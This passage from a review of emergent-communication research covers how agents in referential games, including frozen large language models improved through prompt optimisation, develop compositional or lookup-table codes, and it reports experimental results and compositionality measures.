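| Single concepts only | 100% / 1.00 | 81% / 1.00 | 89% / 0.96 | 48% / 0.52 |
| Both steps | 100% / 1.00 | 99% / 1.00 | 81% / 0.95 | 95% / 0.17 |

Agents that had practised only on single concepts could describe combinations without further training. On the digits they did better than agents that went on to train with phrases, probably because training with phrases has to balance success in the game against maintaining the codebook. The QR codes, which serve as a control, contain the same attributes as the vectors, but in a pattern of dots where they aren't visible as separate parts. Practising on single concepts first didn't help there. Results on everyday photographs were also weaker.

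When the researchers cut the number of targets in the first step from two to one, accuracy barely changed, but the compositionality scores fell almost to chance. The advantage of using two steps also depended on the codebook. Agents trained with Gumbel-softmax or rounded vectors instead showed no consistent benefit.

These results include the clearest disagreement yet between measures of compositionality. On the attribute vectors, the code had a perfect dictionary and scored 0.98 on the bag-of-symbols measure, but only 0.05 on the positional measure, because the sender used no fixed word order.

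Structure of this kind is only partly emergent. The agents invented the link between word and concept, since nobody told them which word should mean "red", but the researchers chose the concepts. They picked targets that shared exactly one listed concept, gave the codebook as many words as there were concepts, and set the length of each message to the number of concepts in the phrase. If they had grouped red squares with blue circles as "matching" items, the agents would presumably have learned a word for "matching". The researchers also designed the way words combine, since the sender lists the closest words.

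*CtD* is therefore weak evidence that agents arrive at compositional codes unaided, as is the question-and-answer game, which had so few symbols that a compositional code was almost the only way to win. It is better evidence for a narrower claim, that agents that have learned words for the parts can describe new wholes without practice. Agents that practised only on wholes mostly failed to do so. *CtD* acknowledges that its method assumes a basic set of concepts, and proposes letting the sender discover that set as the next step.

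### Meanings that do more than overlap

Messages such as "blue triangle" are only trivially compositional, since the phrase applies to whatever is both blue and a triangle. *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) argues that agents in earlier models can't develop non-trivially compositional messages, because those models commonly assume simple states, such as items with fixed attributes, and messages of fixed length.

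Suppose each symbol in each position means "one of the items whose message has this symbol here". A complete message then refers to the items that fit all of its symbols, whatever the code. Even the jumbled Code B works this way, with red square as "aa", red circle as "bb", blue square as "ba" and blue circle as "ab". An "a" in first position means a red square or a blue circle, and an "a" in second position means a red square or a blue square. The only item in both groups is the red square. The definition is so weak that every such code meets it, so a researcher who wants evidence of structure also has to ask whether the groups are sensible, such as red things.

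Human languages distinguish content words, such as "dog" and "run", from function words, such as "the" and "not". In "not red", "not" acts on the meaning of "red" to produce a new group, rather than picking out a group of its own that could overlap with the red things. Steinert-Threlkeld argues that a language can have this distinction only if it is non-trivially compositional.

Steinert-Threlkeld's alternative is a signalling game in which the context changes from round to round. Suppose, for example, that the target is always the largest, smallest, darkest or palest of the candidates. The same grey ball may be the largest in one round and the smallest in the next, so a fixed description of the ball is no use. A sender that can see the candidates could use one symbol for the dimension (size or darkness) and another for the direction (most or least). The symbol for "least" would not refer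 to a fixed group of objects, because what it picks out would depend on the dimension and the other candidates. In his game, agents trained by reinforcement learning did develop a distinction between content words and function words.

In the game with two photographs, a sender that compared the candidates was a problem because its symbols did not refer to anything in either picture. In a game about extremes, the message is meant to express a comparison, so the sender needs access to the context.

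Relations between objects pose a similar problem. "A circle to the left of a square" and "a square to the left of a circle" contain the same words but describe different scenes, so a list of properties can't tell them apart. In *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, Feng, An and Lu gave agents a referential game about the positions of two objects and found that generalisation was the main difficulty. The clean results with codebooks come from phrases that only combine properties, so they don't show that the same training would give agents a word for "left of".

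## Games played by pretrained language models

The agents described so far started with random weights and learned by adjusting them. Since 2024, researchers have also run referential games between large language models whose weights stay fixed. Such a model can adapt only through its prompt, the text it receives before answering, which may contain examples of earlier messages, its own notes or revised instructions. Because it was trained on an enormous amount of text in compositional languages, any structure in its code could come from that training or from the game.

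### One model in both roles

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had copies of Llama 3 70B play sender and receiver. Each of the 27 items had one of three shapes, one of three colours and an amount from one to three, described to the model in a line of text. Each run began with made-up words such as "watopo" and "nafa" for 15 of the items. The sender's prompt listed the other items with their words and marked which words had worked last time. The model completed the list with a word for the target, which replaced the target's old word.

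The receiver chose among four candidates and was right about 70% of the time from the first round. Success hardly improved after that, but over four rounds the words for similar items became more alike. In the most structured code, the start of a word gave the shape and the ending gave the amount, with "su" for one, "pepi" for two and "pitite" for three. The distinction between colours disappeared, so two copies of the second shape were "ginupepi" whether they were blue, orange or green. Dropping colour lowers success only a little in this game, since a code that named only shape and amount would win about 89% of rounds against three random distractors. In runs with more structure, the words for the 12 items left out of play were also more consistent (r = 0.735).

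The researchers then added iterated learning, with six chains of eight generations. Each generation learned from some of the words of whichever agent in the previous generation had the higher topographic similarity. Later generations copied their starting words far more accurately. But the gain in topographic similarity across generations was not significant (p = 0.215), and success did not improve. The words grew longer, and the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%. The evidence that holistic codes gained structure therefore comes mainly from repeated play within a generation.

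Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the codes became ambiguous because the model does not have to memorise them. People forget words, which favours short and regular ones, but the model has the whole list in its prompt every time. Duplicates may also spread by themselves, because a word that already appears twice in the prompt becomes a more probable answer for the next item.

*Shaping Shared Languages* reports the same game with 15 pairs of people and 15 pairs of one person and one model. The human pairs' success rate rose from 52% to 80% over four rounds. They gave distinct words to 84% of the items, compared with 62% for pairs of models, and used shorter words and freer word order. Mixed pairs reached a success rate of only 66%, but their codes were closer to the human codes than to the models', so the model seems to have adapted to the person more than the person did to the model.

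The format of the text may have made structure easier to find. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens. The made-up words were already split into several tokens when the model received them, and the attributes were common English words. The input was therefore already divided into parts, like the attribute vectors in earlier games.

### Notebooks and lookup tables

In *From Signals to Structure*, published in July 2026, two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played 200 rounds with eight objects, each red or blue, circular or square, and small or large. Both agents saw the same four candidates, and both learned the target after each round. Each agent's prompt always contained the last 20 rounds. The paper compares five designs that differed in what else an agent could consult. The table gives averages of three runs in which messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of three.

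| Memory besides the last 20 rounds | Success in the last 50 rounds | Topographic similarity | Objects that share a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Shared table of messages that had worked | 83% | 0.00 | 25% |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% | 0.00 | 25% |
| Private list of ten slots, one edit per round | 53% | 0.18 | 63% |
| The same list plus a general note | 46% | 0.12 | 46% |

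The shared table gave the best results, but it worked as a lookup table in which similar objects did not tend to have similar messages. The ten-slot lists showed structure early on, then filled with outdated, contradictory entries. The general note was meant to hold insights such as "position 1 gives the colour", but by round 30 it held generic reminders to reuse messages that worked.

Agents with no extra memory had the highest topographic similarity, but a code can score high on this measure even when its messages are ambiguous. For example, a code that gives colour and shape but never size scores 0.73, although every object shares its message with another, because objects that share a message are similar. Three-quarters of the objects in these agents' code shared messages, so the receiver often had to use the candidates to work out which one the sender meant.

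The agents came closest to a compositional code when they used the notebook. In each of the three runs, at least one position in the message came to stand for a single feature, although the rest of the code was irregular. In another run, where messages had two symbols from a vocabulary of five, the sender's notebook assigned A to red, B to small, C to blue, D to circle and E to square. The receiver still kept a list of whole messages and was right 88% of the time. As in Freeborn's signalling games, a sender's messages can have parts that the receiver does not use.

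These cases were exceptions, and the agents on both sides usually ended up with lookup tables. In a small world they gain little from a compositional code, since a list of eight messages is barely longer than a dictionary of six feature words.

Limiting the agents to eight possible messages did not help either. Only 48 of the 40,320 one-to-one codes then give each feature its own position. Average topographic similarity was 0.16 with a notebook and 0.20 without. Success averaged 54% in both designs, and most of the eight runs of each either worked fairly well or stayed poor. The researchers' explanation is that when two objects get the same message early on, the agents have no spare messages to fix the mistake. With 25 possible messages, success rose to 87% with a notebook and 75% without. All of these results come from one small model and few runs, and the differences between designs were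 often no larger than those between runs.

### Two different models and one bit of reward

When the same model plays both sender and receiver, its two copies may understand each other because they have the same habits. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in games with pictures, reported in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. When sender and receiver invented their vocabularies separately, pairs of the same model understood each other better than pairs of different models did.

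Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, therefore used models from different providers, with GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. The objects were strings of four letters from a set of eight, such as "zjvx", which makes 4,096 objects. Training worked as follows:

1. The sender reads an object and sends 12 symbols, each of which is either g or m.
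2. The receiver reads the message and chooses among eight candidates.
3. Both agents learn one bit, whether the choice was right. After a mistake, the receiver does not find out what the target was.
4. Each agent's next prompt includes up to 19 past rounds and the rule it last wrote down.
5. At intervals, a separate optimiser for each agent shows some of that agent's scored rounds to a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, which rewrites the agent's instructions. The optimiser keeps the new version if it scores better on a validation set.

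Neither optimiser has access to the other agent's rounds. The original instructions contain no code. The letters of the objects never appear in messages, so the sender cannot copy the object into its message.

Twelve binary symbols are exactly enough to give each letter its own block of three. In the code the agents developed, "zjvx" was ggm mgm gmm mmm. A receiver that did not know the code could still exploit repeated letters, because an object with two identical letters would produce two identical blocks. Anand and colleagues calculated that this strategy alone would succeed 58.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and used it as their baseline. The table shows success on 99 objects the agents had never seen.

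| Instructions | Past rounds in the prompt during the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 33.3% |
| Original | Yes | 24.6% |
| Optimised without past rounds | No | 45.1% |
| Optimised with past rounds | Yes | 89.2% |
| Optimised with past rounds | No | 90.6% |

The last row shows that the agents no longer needed their memory once the optimisers had written the code into their instructions. Both sets of instructions contained the same plain-text table of eight letters and eight blocks, which makes this code much easier to inspect than one stored in a network's weights. The code scored 0.85 on positional disentanglement, which is 1 when each position depends on a single letter. The researchers repeated each test three times with the same trained agents, so these figures do not show how much results vary between training runs.

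### When the letters no longer fit

In a harder version, the objects were the 216 possible strings of three letters from a set of six, and messages had eight binary symbols. Encoding each letter in its own block would take nine symbols, because two symbols can distinguish only four letters, so each block needs three. The 256 possible messages are still enough to give every object its own, but the code has to represent the object as a whole.

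The sender used a place-value code. It numbered the letters x, z, j, k, q and b from 0 to 5, read the object as a number in base 6 and wrote that number in binary. For "kbq", this gives 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, which is 10001110 in binary, or wpppwwwp with w for 1 and p for 0. Changing the k to a q changes four of the eight symbols, so no symbol stands for a letter. The code is compositional by Korbak and colleagues' broad definition, but not by the narrower one. Even a perfect version scores only 0.33 on positional disentanglement.

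With the original set-up, the agents succeeded on 11.2% of unseen objects, compared with a baseline of 5.6%. The receiver could not discover the sender's rule, but when given it, was right 96.8% of the time. There are 5,760 place-value rules of this kind, and three confirmed object-message pairs are enough to identify the right one 69% of the time. The receiver's memory contained only 1.17 such pairs on average, because most rounds failed. While the receiver was mostly guessing, the sender faced almost no penalty for reusing a message for several objects, and 124 of the 216 objects ended up sharing one.

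The researchers made three changes:

- **A penalty for reused messages.** The sender's optimiser lowered the score of instructions that gave two objects the same message.
- **A memory that keeps successes.** The receiver's memory dropped failed rounds first. In two comparisons with a fixed sender, this raised the number of confirmed pairs in view from between one and two to between 13 and 15. Success rose from 9.1% to 14.5% in one comparison and from 5.5% to 9.6% in the other.
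- **Training in sequence.** The optimiser trained the sender first, and the receiver's training began once the sender had settled on a rule.

Even with the penalty, the sender settled on a place-value rule in only four of seven attempts. In one of the failures, the first rewrite of its instructions contained the correct rule, but the receiver could not yet interpret the messages. Those rounds earned no reward, and the next rewrite prohibited the rule. Untrained networks have a similar difficulty, because a good message earns no reward until the partner understands it.

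Training the receiver then produced either a partial code or a nearly complete one:

| Model that rewrote the receiver's instructions | Runs | Success on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 10 | 14.1% on average |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 10 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 4 | 87.3% on average |

In the partial runs, the receiver worked out the first letter and mostly guessed the others. One receiver's instructions divided the message into groups of three, three and two symbols, as if it were a positional code. All 14 runs began with a sender that had already settled on a rule, so the chance of reaching a working code from scratch is lower than the table suggests. The method's success also depended on which model played which role. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the sender, it did not settle on a rule in either of two attempts.

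### What the models already know

Because pretrained language models have already learned human language, Bailey and colleagues doubt that games played by them can identify the pressures that lead to compositional behaviour. They accept that these models are useful for studying how a language changes through use and transmission, but consider untrained agents the proper test of why a network with no language would invent a compositional one.

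The place-value game supports their objection. The base-6 rule appeared in the sender's instructions at the first rewrite, before the receiver had understood anything, so successful communication cannot have produced it. The sender numbered the letters in the order its prompt listed them. Claude Opus 4.8 evidently already knew about number bases and binary, and the game's reward mainly affected whether the rule survived. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show how much of the structure comes from the models' prior knowledge.

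Prior knowledge does not explain everything. The receiver's prompt listed the letters in a different order from the sender's, so the receiver could learn the sender's numbering only from rounds it won. In the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, models from different companies wrote the two agents' instructions, so the match between them cannot be due to a single author's habits.

GPT-5.4 mini produced lookup tables, so knowing compositional languages was not enough to make agents use a compositional code. Researchers can therefore use games between language models to test when agents that can combine parts do so, much as Mankewitz and Hawkins tested English speakers. They can also compare a model's habits, such as reusing a word for several items, with people's. To separate the effect of play from that of pretraining, they could ask the same model to invent a code without playing, then score that code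 and the one from the game on the same measures.
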